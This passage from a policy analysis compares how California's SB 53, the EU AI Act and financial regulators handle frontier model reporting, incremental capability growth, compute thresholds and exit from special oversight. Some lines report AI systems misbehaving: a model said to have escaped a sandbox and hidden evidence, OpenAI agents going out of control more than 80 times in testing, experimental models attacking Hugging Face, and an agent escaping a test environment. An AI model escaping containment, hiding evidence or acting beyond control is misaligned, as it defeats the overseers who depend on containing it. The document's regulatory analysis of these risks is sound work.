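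SB 53 has no approval stage, so it did not require Anthropic to hold the model back. *Overview*, a summary of the report, says the company's own policy did not require it either. Anthropic based its decision on test results, including an 84% success rate at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old, succeeded 15.2% of the time.

Caution is a plausible motive. If a model can suddenly find flaws across widely used software, releasing it to everyone at once gives attackers access as early as defenders. *Claude Mythos Escaped Sandbox, Hid Evidence* reports that Anthropic also gave up sales and committed up to $100 million in free use of the model for its partners. If the company had only wanted attention, it could have spent less to get it.

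But the announcement was also good publicity. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to sell is telling investors and future customers how powerful it is. Partners who build the model into their security work may later pay for it. A reputation for restraint can also help a company when legislators are writing rules. The $100 million commitment was in credits for Anthropic's own service, which cost the company less than $100 million to provide.

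OpenAI set a precedent in 2019 when it withheld its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous, then released it later that year. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 for selected partners and Fable 5 for the public. The delay may have given people time to repair software and Anthropic time to build safeguards for the public version, so a later release does not show that the first warning was insincere.

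Outsiders can judge the claim without settling the question of motive. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. OpenBSD's maintainers can check whether that flaw exists. A claim that a model is safe is much harder to check, because no single result would confirm it.

### Models kept inside the company

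Anthropic published a report on Mythos Preview even though few people could use the model. A developer that uses a model only internally may publish nothing. SB 53 requires a report when a developer deploys a new frontier model, that is, makes it available to others for purposes beyond development or testing.

Some duties apply earlier. For example, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The public does not see these summaries, because the statute exempts them from the state's public records law. In the EU, notification can come before training starts, but the developer still supplies the information.

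Internal models are no longer a minor exception. In its complaint, the California Department of Justice alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. It also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk that rapid progress will very soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control.

Experimental models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. According to the same complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of those incidents may have fallen outside SB 53's reporting duty, which generally covers loss of control only when it causes injury or damage.

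OpenAI has asked California to close part of this gap. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wants the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or evaluation. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, said the change could create a "moat" by imposing costs that smaller competitors would struggle to pay, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. Legislators could reduce the burden on smaller competitors by limiting the new duty to large developers.

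If a developer does not have to publish until it releases a model, it can delay publication for as long as it keeps the model internal. Meanwhile, it may be using the model heavily, including to build the next one. A law could avoid this delay by adding a second trigger for publication, such as the first day more than a set number of employees or agents use the model for ordinary work.

### How futures exchanges certify their own products

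Since 2000, the Commodity Exchange Act has allowed American futures exchanges to list a new contract by certifying in writing that the contract complies with the law. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates the exchanges where people trade these contracts. An exchange that certifies a contract must explain it and give its reasons for thinking it lawful.

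An exchange can instead ask the CFTC for approval, which takes longer but gives more certainty. Changes to an exchange's rules follow a third timetable:

| Type of filing | Normal wait | Extra time if the issues are "novel or complex" |
|---|---|---|
| New product, certified by the exchange | One business day | None |
| Rule change, certified by the exchange | 10 business days | Up to 90 days |
| Product or rule submitted for approval | 45 days | Up to 45 days |

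The CFTC therefore has no general power to delay a certified product because it is novel, even though novelty is most likely in new products. It can suspend a listing during proceedings against the exchange for false certification. It can also take 90 days to review contracts on a few sensitive subjects, including war, terrorism and gaming.

Under this arrangement, the exchanges CME and Cboe certified bitcoin futures on December 1, 2017. Trading began at Cboe nine days later and at CME a week after that. The CFTC's chairman, J. Christopher Giancarlo, described bitcoin as unlike any commodity the agency had dealt with before, but there was no formal finding about its novelty before trading began.

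The process was less hasty than the dates suggest. CFTC staff had discussed the contracts with the exchanges beforehand, and the exchanges agreed to changes meant to protect customers and keep trading orderly. They had good reason to cooperate because they need the CFTC's goodwill for every later product. But the discussions were private, and the Futures Industry Association, whose members help cover the losses if a trader defaults, complained that the public had no chance to debate the risks first.

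AI developers would probably also cooperate with a regulator they had to face repeatedly. But exchanges operate under federal supervision, and the CFTC can watch trading in a new contract from the first day. No American agency can monitor the use of a frontier model as closely. An exchange also cannot lawfully list a contract without filing, whereas a developer can usually release a model without declaring anything.

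### What makes a declaration worth believing

A fine encourages honesty only if it is large relative to what a developer would gain by lying. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for any developer it applies to, since they all take in more than $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. Suppose Larkfield, the company behind Heron, has annual revenue of $2 billion and would lose $20 million in sales if it honestly rated a new model as dangerous. Even if Larkfield were certain to be caught, the fines would not match the lost sales unless the state found at least 20 violations. If the maximum were 3% of annual revenue, as it can be in the EU, Larkfield could be fined $60 million. Honesty would then be cheaper if the chance of being caught and fined the full amount were above one in three.

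That chance depends largely on people inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Its protection may not cover an employee who counts training compute and knows that the company has misclassified a model, but has no role in managing the model's risks. California's general whistleblower law should protect that employee, but someone deciding whether to risk a career may want more explicit protection. Insiders can also report omissions that readers of the published documents may never notice, such as a test that nobody ran.

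Outside auditors can check some facts without access to secrets about every decision. They could confirm Larkfield's compute total, or find out whether a promised safeguard was running on the day of release. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. An audit of the safeguards would have settled only part of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because somebody would still have had to decide what the framework meant. Model Republic points out that no independent body resolves such disputes before a model's release.

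A default could settle many of them. If a developer promises to assign a risk tier but doesn't, the law could place the model in the highest tier until the developer publishes a lower one with reasons. If a framework is unclear, the stricter reading could apply until the developer amends it. Similarly, courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. Under the stricter reading, OpenAI would have had to add the disputed safeguards or change its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

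This would work badly if developers could respond by promising almost nothing, so the law would have to specify some of what a framework must contain, such as which risks need a rating and when. It would also have to allow for cautious declarations like the one OpenAI made about cybersecurity. For example, a developer that rates a model as dangerous before it has proof could get a short period to put the matching safeguards in place. It could not release the model during that period, but it would not be fined for declaring the danger early.

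## Capabilities that grow by small steps

California's SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model, and some safety policies require new tests when a model becomes much more capable. Somebody has to decide when a model has changed enough to trigger either duty. Developers can improve a model through a long series of updates, each too minor to seem worth a full assessment, and the model may end up with abilities that nobody has assessed.

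### Which earlier model to compare with

Suppose a rule requires a full assessment when a model becomes four times as capable, on whatever scale the rule uses. Larkfield has fully assessed Heron, and each later release is 1.5 times as capable as the one before:

| Release after the assessment | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
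| Second | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Third | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Fourth | 1.5 times | 5.1 times (assessment due) |

If Larkfield compares each release with the previous one, it never has to do another assessment. After eight releases, Heron would be about 26 times as capable as the only version Larkfield had fully assessed. If Larkfield instead compares each release with the last fully assessed model, the fourth and eighth releases trigger assessments.

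Comparing a new model with the last assessed one also makes gradual change easier to detect. If each update adds two points to a benchmark score with a three-point margin of error, nobody can tell a single improvement from chance. After five updates the difference is ten points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

This works only if Larkfield changes the reference model after a full assessment and at no other time. If it ran a quick check on each release and then used that release as the new reference, it would in effect be comparing each release with the previous one again. Larkfield also has to keep a working copy of the assessed version. When a model starts to score near the maximum on the old tests, Larkfield has to write harder ones, and it can measure the total change only by running both versions on them.

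Even then, the third release would be on sale without a full assessment, despite being 3.4 times as capable as the assessed version. A lower trigger would narrow that gap but require more assessments.

### When developers promise to test again

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company has since replaced, compared each model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. A new assessment was due if the model showed at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute" on tests in risky subjects, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer called for it, which the officer could do at any time.

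Effective compute expresses an improvement as the extra training compute the older model would have needed to match it. If a developer doubles its training compute and also finds a method that makes each operation twice as useful, effective compute rises fourfold, although an ordinary count would only double. Effective compute therefore includes improvements in method that ordinary compute thresholds miss, but Anthropic described the concept as fairly new and its measurement as an open research question.

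If Heron had a release every two months, the fourfold trigger would apply after eight months. The six-month trigger would apply first, at the third release. Anthropic could also limit further training to less than a fourfold increase if a model was just below a capability threshold, because a small improvement could be enough to reach it.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. It called for a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. A reply argued that the policy already required this. Although the dispute is over one word, a trigger depends on someone checking for it often enough.

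Stelling and colleagues found that only one of the twelve policies they reviewed, Anthropic's, set testing intervals by both time and compute. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to test every three months or when performance increased sixfold. At Heron's rate of improvement, a sixfold increase would take five releases. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this criterion, mostly because they had not committed to any regular schedule.

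Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on scheduled reporting. Every three to six months, the company must publish a risk report covering all its publicly available models, however little they have changed. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The policy does not set a numerical threshold for "significantly".

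The earlier analysis used for comparison can be in a system card, and Anthropic publishes a card with each new model. If every card analyses the relevant risks, the basis for comparison changes with every release, and a series of modest improvements might never require a separate analysis. How much this matters depends on how thorough the cards are. The regular risk reports limit the problem, since no more than six months should pass between them.

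Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together, if it can justify the grouping. This avoids repetition, but small differences between successive models can add up. Each release of Heron may closely resemble the one before it, while the eighth has little in common with the first. A developer should therefore compare every model in a group with the one it tested.

### One training run, one model

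The European Commission treats everything that a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, from the start of that run until people stop using the model. The original developer therefore does not have to decide whether each update creates a new model. If Larkfield fine-tunes Heron and sells the results as Heron 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, all three count as the original model. A new large pre-training run would create a new model.

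The provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout this period, so Larkfield cannot claim that an update is too minor to be covered. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before important decisions.

However, the guidelines do not specify how much improvement requires a thorough reassessment. Larkfield could run light checks for months and argue that it was meeting its continuing duty. It also has to notify the Commission when the model meets the compute threshold, but this normally happens only once. The Commission would not learn of a large improvement two years later through the notification rule alone, although the AI Office could ask for documents.

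Treating all the versions as one model also affects deadlines. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies that deadline to a model's entire lifecycle. A much-improved version released in 2026 could have a later deadline than a weaker but entirely new model released that year.

### When another company changes the model

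A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Suppose that Brindle, the recruitment software company from an earlier section, spends 5 × 10^23 FLOP on fine-tuning. It could start with either of two models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens:

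| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 400 billion |
| Original training compute | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| One third of that | 2.4 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Brindle's compute as a share of the original | 69% | 1.4% |
| Does Brindle become a provider? | Yes | No |

The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat models of different sizes equally. Training a larger model on the same text takes more compute, so Brindle's budget would be enough to train the small model on about 10 trillion tokens but the large one on only about 200 billion. A fixed compute threshold would therefore cover minor changes to large models while missing major changes to small ones.

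If Brindle does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces it with a legal threshold. The limit is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. If Brindle used 5 × 10^24 on the large model, it would become a provider only if the original developer had kept its compute total secret.

When a modifier passes the limit for a systemic-risk model, the law presumes that the new version is also a systemic-risk model, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the special duties. A modifier below the limit takes on none of the special duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that the provider should consider the effects of smaller ones.

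A threshold of one third is probably too high for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning behind the large gains in mathematics by DeepSeek's R1-Zero, described earlier, used only about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Another company doing the same training would have stayed below the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third and says the rule is mainly intended for the future. Because the compute figure is only a guide, the Commission could still argue that a modification that used less compute had caused a significant change. But the modifier would have had little warning.

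Several companies might also modify a model in turn. If three each add 20% of the original compute, they add 60% in total, but none of them exceeds a third. The guidelines have no rule for combining these contributions. If Larkfield had done the same work itself, its continuing duties would have covered all of it.

One solution would be to pass on a running total with the model, so that whichever company took the total past a third had to assess the result. But that company might have made only a trivial change. It would be fairer to let it rely on any assessments the earlier modifiers had done.

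It can also be unclear who modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through a developer's online service, because the customer chooses the training data but the developer keeps the model's parameters on its own servers. The Commission would decide case by case, and considers control of the parameters a potentially important factor.

### California's running total

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) also counts the computation used in a developer's later modifications along with the original training run. Suppose a model starts at 8 × 10^25 operations and each update adds 6 × 10^24. The third update brings the total to 9.8 × 10^25, and the fourth brings it to 1.04 × 10^26, above the threshold of 10^26, although each update is only 6% of that threshold.

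A company that only fine-tunes another developer's frontier model is probably not covered. The statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and a company that makes only small modifications has not done so.

After a model passes the threshold, the total no longer determines when the developer must publish another report. The developer must publish one with each new frontier model or "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute does not define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Frontier developers with lower revenue make the same decision but do not have to publish their method.

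Some flexibility was sensible because legislators could hardly have listed every kind of modification in advance. But the statute also leaves open which version of the existing model the developer should use for comparison. If Larkfield's framework measured each change from the previous release, Heron could improve 26-fold without a new report. The legislature could prevent this by requiring developers to measure from the last version for which they published a report.

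Large developers send the state summaries of risks from internal use. These summaries depend less on this choice because they are due every three months, unless the developer gives the state another reasonable schedule in writing.

### Measuring changes in behaviour

The amount of compute used to modify a model may be a poor guide to the modification's effect. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing how the original and modified versions behave. That proposal and the study of benchmark scores by Hobbhahn and colleagues are outside advice, not the Commission's position.

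The method they prefer gives each model a capability profile, which records its level in four broad cognitive domains. Testers work out the levels from how well the model answers questions of increasing difficulty. They then add up the differences between the original model's levels (a) and the modified model's levels (b), ignoring whether each difference is a gain or a loss:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

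If d is above a chosen threshold, the regulator could treat the modified version as a new model, or count this as one reason to do so.

Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this formula partly because it works for a series of small changes. Suppose the threshold is 1, and two updates each raise a different domain by 0.6. Each version is 0.6 away from the one before, but the second is 1.2 away from the original. Another formula they considered uses only the largest change in any one domain. It would still put the second version 0.6 away from the original, and the distance would stay at 0.6 even if a third and fourth update raised the remaining domains by 0.6.

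The formula counts losses as well as gains. A developer that removed a model's knowledge of weapons might therefore have produced a "new" model. A regulator concerned mainly with danger could count only the gains.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe a way to compare answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called chance adjusted probability agreement, which other researchers developed:

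κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would give the same answer. Suppose both versions of a model get 80% of questions right, and each question has four options. Unrelated models would both be right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If the two versions agree on 90% of the questions, κ is about 0.71. A κ of 1 means they always give the same answer, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers.

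The two methods can give different results. If a model answered nearly every question as before but started to solve a much harder group of problems, its answers would look similar overall while its capability profile would change considerably. In contrast, a model fine-tuned only on virology might keep almost the same broad profile but answer virology questions very differently.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can perform. This makes sense for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, but a narrow gain in virology could be more dangerous than a broad improvement. A regulator could cover both by adding a few tests in dangerous subjects to the profile. Neither method reliably detects a change in a model's tendencies, such as a greater readiness to help with harmful requests, which Pacchiardi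 and colleagues leave for later work.

Because testing every update is expensive, the study also considers signs of change that are cheaper to measure, such as the compute, money or data that went into a modification. It suggests experiments to find which of these predict a change in behaviour. For example, researchers could store several models' parameters at lower and lower precision, measure each model's capability profile at each step, and see how well the loss of precision predicts the change in the profile. Similar experiments with fine-tuning could test the Commission's one-third rule.

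Pacchiardi and colleagues report no results from such experiments, and they set no threshold for either method because they consider that a policy decision. Their study therefore offers no evidence on whether a third is the right figure. They also know of no way to calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model, and they doubt that one will exist soon.

### Updates to high-risk systems

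The AI Act has a separate test for changes to high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess whether it meets the legal requirements. A later change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and the change affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment.

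*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), examines how this might work in practice. Several CERRE members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the project. In one example, a retailer uses an approved tool to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using the tool to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, these changes together are probably a substantial modification.

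Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the tool on the past year's applications or lower the score needed to reach the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. Each could pass as routine maintenance, but retraining can slightly change how the tool treats different groups of applicants, and these changes could add up over several years. Authorities can compare the current tool with the original assessment, but the definition refers to "a change", so a provider might argue that it has to consider each change separately.

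Providers can also avoid new assessments by planning for changes in advance. CERRE points out that they can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. If Brindle plans to retrain its tool every year and limits how much the results for any group may change, it is reasonable to exempt the retraining from a new assessment. If the plan sets no such limits, the tool could keep changing indefinitely without one.

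Updating one AI system can also cause problems in another that hasn't changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses those ratings to decide how closely to monitor the patients afterwards. The provider of the first system updates it as planned, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the monitoring system may become less reliable, although neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

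The EU's general guidance on product rules lets a company reassess a modified product without repeating tests on aspects that the change does not affect. This would make regular reassessment cheaper for a hiring tool. It would help less with a general-purpose model, because training that improves programming may also change the model's abilities in other subjects, so the developer has to test those too.

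### Better tools and prompts

A model can also become more useful without further training. Suppose that Larkfield finishes training its model Heron in January, when Heron can complete 20% of a set of difficult tasks. Better instructions raise this share to 30% in March, and a search tool raises it to 45% in May. In July, Larkfield has several copies of Heron check one another's work, and the share rises to about 68%. Heron now completes about 3.4 times as many of the tasks as it did in January, but its training compute has not changed.

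Whether this counts as a change depends on whether the rule covers the model or the whole system. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not treat prompts or tools as modifications because these leave the model unchanged, although the researchers accept that performance may improve. CERRE counts new tools and revised instructions as changes that could alter the risks of a high-risk system. In California, a developer could reasonably argue that Heron with a search tool was or was not a "substantially modified version".

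In 2025, Anthropic tracked these improvements by calendar time because it had no better measure. According to Stelling and colleagues, Microsoft promised to retest its models at least every six months for the same reason, but seven of the twelve companies had said little or nothing about how such improvements affected their assessments. A time limit is crude because it ignores how fast models improve, but the next test comes due without anyone having to notice an improvement or agree on its size.

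A developer also needs a safety margin to cover the time between tests. Anthropic's 2025 policy required evidence that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold before the next round of tests, barring surprising advances in widely available techniques. At Heron's rate of improvement, a developer that tested every six months would need the model to start each interval at less than 30% of the dangerous level.

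The margin would have to be much larger for an open-weight model. Users can keep adding tools for years after they download it, and if a later test shows that the model has become dangerous, the developer cannot take it back.

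## Changing the criteria and ending special treatment

A developer that tests every update may still be using an outdated criterion. When EU legislators chose a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023, only a handful of models were above it. Lawmakers have to settle who can change such criteria and who decides when a model no longer needs special oversight. The EU and California have given very different bodies the power to change the criteria, and both have paid much less attention to deciding when special oversight should end.

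### How the European threshold can change

Most of the AI Act can change only through new legislation. The Commission can amend some parts itself, including the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold for systemic-risk models, according to questions and answers reproduced by itm.nrw (2025). It does so by delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law under a power granted by the European Parliament and the Council. They can block a delegated act but cannot rewrite it.

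Article 51(3), reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to "reflect the state of the art". The article gives two examples of relevant developments, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. They support opposite changes, so the Commission has to decide which matters more. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The reason to raise it is that more efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold.

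In a document dated January 20, 2025, France asked for a new threshold, criteria and indicators to be in place before the duties began that August, Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. By July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission planned to brief governments in September.

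The review then moved slowly. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that listed the threshold review among the year's priorities but "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April the Commission still had not committed to a change. In May, 16 months after France's request, the Commission still gave the threshold as 10^25 and described it as "currently under review".

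Postponing work on the criteria may matter more than the delay over the compute threshold. Better criteria would let the Commission classify models by something other than compute. Without them, classification depends almost entirely on where the threshold is set.

### What the drafters of the code expected

The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and to consider thresholds based on capabilities. They also wanted developers to have a fast, reliable way to contest the presumption. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) fairly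 summarises this as a request for a higher threshold, although the experts wrote only of "updating" it.

In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025), who works at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity, contrasts the 5 to 15 companies with the roughly 33 models above the threshold at the time. The gap is smaller than it looks because one company can have several models. The class was probably only a little larger than the drafters intended, since Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations above 10^25 at the end of 2024. Their warning about the coming years is the stronger complaint.

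A faster way to contest the presumption would help even if the compute threshold stayed the same. The Commission now has no deadline for answering a challenge. A 60-day limit would free a mediocre model from special oversight sooner, while keeping that oversight for better models trained with the same amount of compute.

### Raising the threshold or lowering it

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. This is another outside study that the Joint Research Centre published, and it does not represent the Commission's position. They want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that a small staff can examine each one properly. They think the current threshold also covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Because the compute used for leading models grows four- to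 fivefold a year, a threshold meant to keep up with them would have to double roughly every six months.

One argument for lowering the threshold is that algorithms are becoming more efficient. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, says algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. A threshold would have to halve every 16 months to keep covering the same abilities.

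These two rates of change pull a threshold apart quickly. Starting from 10^25, the figures after two years would be:

| Aim | Change each year | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep pace with the largest training runs | Multiply by 4 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Keep covering the same level of ability | Divide by about 1.7 | 3.5 × 10^24 |

The results differ by a factor of about 45. Heron, at 1.2 × 10^25, would leave the class if the Commission followed the largest runs and stay in it if the Commission followed ability. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24, would be just outside the class either way.

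Erben and colleagues recognise that the choice depends on the threshold's purpose. A regulator that mainly wants early knowledge of new capabilities should raise the threshold, because it would learn little from a model that dozens of others have overtaken. That reason for dropping the older model does not apply if the regulator wants to prevent harm. The AI Act's duties serve both purposes. Evaluating a model is partly meant to show what it can do, while protecting it from theft is useful for as long as a thief could do damage with it.

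Raising the threshold to 10^26 would release most of the models that Epoch AI has counted above 10^25, including Llama 3.1 405B, from special oversight, even though their capabilities would not have changed. Erben and colleagues answer that the Commission could still designate any that remained dangerous. But it would have to make a separate case for each, and a shortage of staff was one of the reasons for raising the threshold.

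After 2018 the Federal Reserve had a comparable power over banks the size of Silicon Valley Bank, but it chose lighter rules for most of them. The power to bring firms back under supervision does little good unless someone uses it in time.

Keeping an old model in the class may also take less work than supporters of a higher threshold assume. Under the code of practice, a developer does not have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still hold. For a model that has barely changed, most of the remaining work would be monitoring, security and incident reports. The developer would still have to check whether new tools had made the old assessment unreliable, but that takes much less work than starting again.

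Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would bring in many older systems along with the efficient new ones. A regulator would also struggle to choose the right figure. Measuring efficiency at the frontier means training very large models with and without a particular improvement, which almost no one can afford. Erben and colleagues suggest that enforcement authorities could pay for a few targeted experiments.

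The current compute threshold covers too many models and also misses some capable ones. According to a comment quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, many models are now probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek has reached frontier capabilities with less compute. Raising or lowering the threshold cannot correct both errors, so the comment calls for benchmarks and other indicators as well as an adjustment, work that the Commission has put off.

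Developers could also exploit frequent reviews. Erben and colleagues warn that companies could time their training runs around a review, or reveal selected information to influence the result. They suggest publishing the likely range of future thresholds, since a training run takes two to six months and developers need to plan. They also admit that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier, which shows why reviews have to be frequent.

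### California's yearly recommendation

California's legislators twice considered letting an official body change who was covered. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have created a Board of Frontier Models with the power to update the law's scope by regulation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have given the Attorney General a similar power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (September 2025) lists removing this power among the changes made to satisfy opponents. The list also includes raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

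Whatever the motive for the removal, a reasonable argument for it is that the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, would have decided both whom the law covered and whom to sue under it.

The California Department of Technology, which took over the task, can only advise. Each year it must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and recommend to the legislature whether to change them. It must consider similar thresholds elsewhere, follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes, and take input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. It should also favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they train or deploy a model, and that outsiders can verify.

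No measure of a model itself does well on all three of those last points:

| Measure | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Fairly | Roughly, from records of chips used |
| General benchmark scores | No | Fairly | Yes, with access to the model |
| Tests for help with weapons | No | No | Partly |
| Developer's revenue last year | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the accounts are audited |

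The list of considerations favours definitions that are easy to administer, and it does not include danger. Revenue fits the list best, although it is no measure of what a model can do. The department can still raise the subject of danger, because it must assess evidence relevant to the law's purposes, which include managing catastrophic risk. But the statute calls for a definition of "frontier model" that covers models at the frontier of development, which favours raising the threshold as the frontier moves.

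The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, and planned to publish them with the commenters' names. In August, the State of California's *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of agency reports, showed that the first report was due on January 1, 2027, and that nothing had been filed yet.

Reason Foundation doubts that the department can persuade the legislature to act. Even if it succeeds, a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, when the largest training runs could be four or five times bigger than at the time of the recommendation. New York and Illinois now use the same definition as California, so if only California changed its definition, developers would face two definitions instead of one.

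The European design is much faster in theory, but the Commission has no deadline for using its power to change the threshold and had not used it by May 2026. California's department must meet a deadline every year but cannot make changes itself. The annual deadline is the more useful part of California's arrangement, and the Commission could adopt it by publishing a decision each year, with reasons, even when it leaves the threshold unchanged.

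### How the Federal Reserve ended a programme for novel activities

Changing a threshold moves many models into or out of special oversight at once. A regulator can also decide that it has learned enough about an activity to stop treating it as new. The Federal Reserve gave this reason for ending its novel activities programme.

The programme covered technology partnerships, cryptocurrency business (such as holding customers' coins or lending against them), and projects using distributed ledgers, the shared transaction records on which cryptocurrencies run. It also covered banks that relied heavily on cryptocurrency or financial technology companies as customers. The banks kept their usual supervisors, who worked with specialists from the programme.

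The Federal Reserve returned these activities to ordinary supervision in August 2025, two years after the programme began. It could have learned a good deal in that time, but the decision also fitted a wider change of policy. A new administration friendlier to cryptocurrency had taken office in January, and in April the Federal Reserve had stopped expecting banks to notify it before starting cryptocurrency business. Both may have contributed to the decision, but outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered without a published test of the Federal Reserve's understanding.

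The ending also mattered less than it might seem, since examiners still supervise every bank involved. An AI model that leaves special oversight is subject to much weaker ordinary rules. In the EU, its developer would still have to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires anyone to check whether the model is dangerous. In California, SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold. A mistaken exit would therefore be harder to notice than in banking, so a regulator should ask for better evidence before allowing one.

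### What an exit test would need

The obvious evidence is a record of use without serious harm, but such a record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose that 33 similar models are in use for a year and none contributes to a catastrophe. If each had the same independent chance p of doing so, the probability of a clean year would be:

(1 − p)^33

This falls to 5% only when p is about 8.7%. By the usual statistical standard, the clean year therefore rules out only a yearly risk above about 9% for each model, which would be intolerable. We could learn far more from the same year about common harms such as fraud, because there would be many cases to count.

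A regulator would learn more from near misses, such as a blocked attempt to get help with a weapon or an agent that escaped its test environment without hurting anyone. California will receive fewer reports of these than it might have, because legislators narrowed several categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries from January 2027, but they will be anonymised and combined, so readers will not be able to tell whether Heron had no incidents or most of them. An exit decision would have to be based on the original reports.

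A regulator would also need to know that defences against the model work. Heron's own filters don't count when Larkfield contests the presumption, and they should not count towards ending its special treatment either, unless Larkfield has to keep them afterwards. Defences outside the company are better grounds for ending it, if somebody has tested them.

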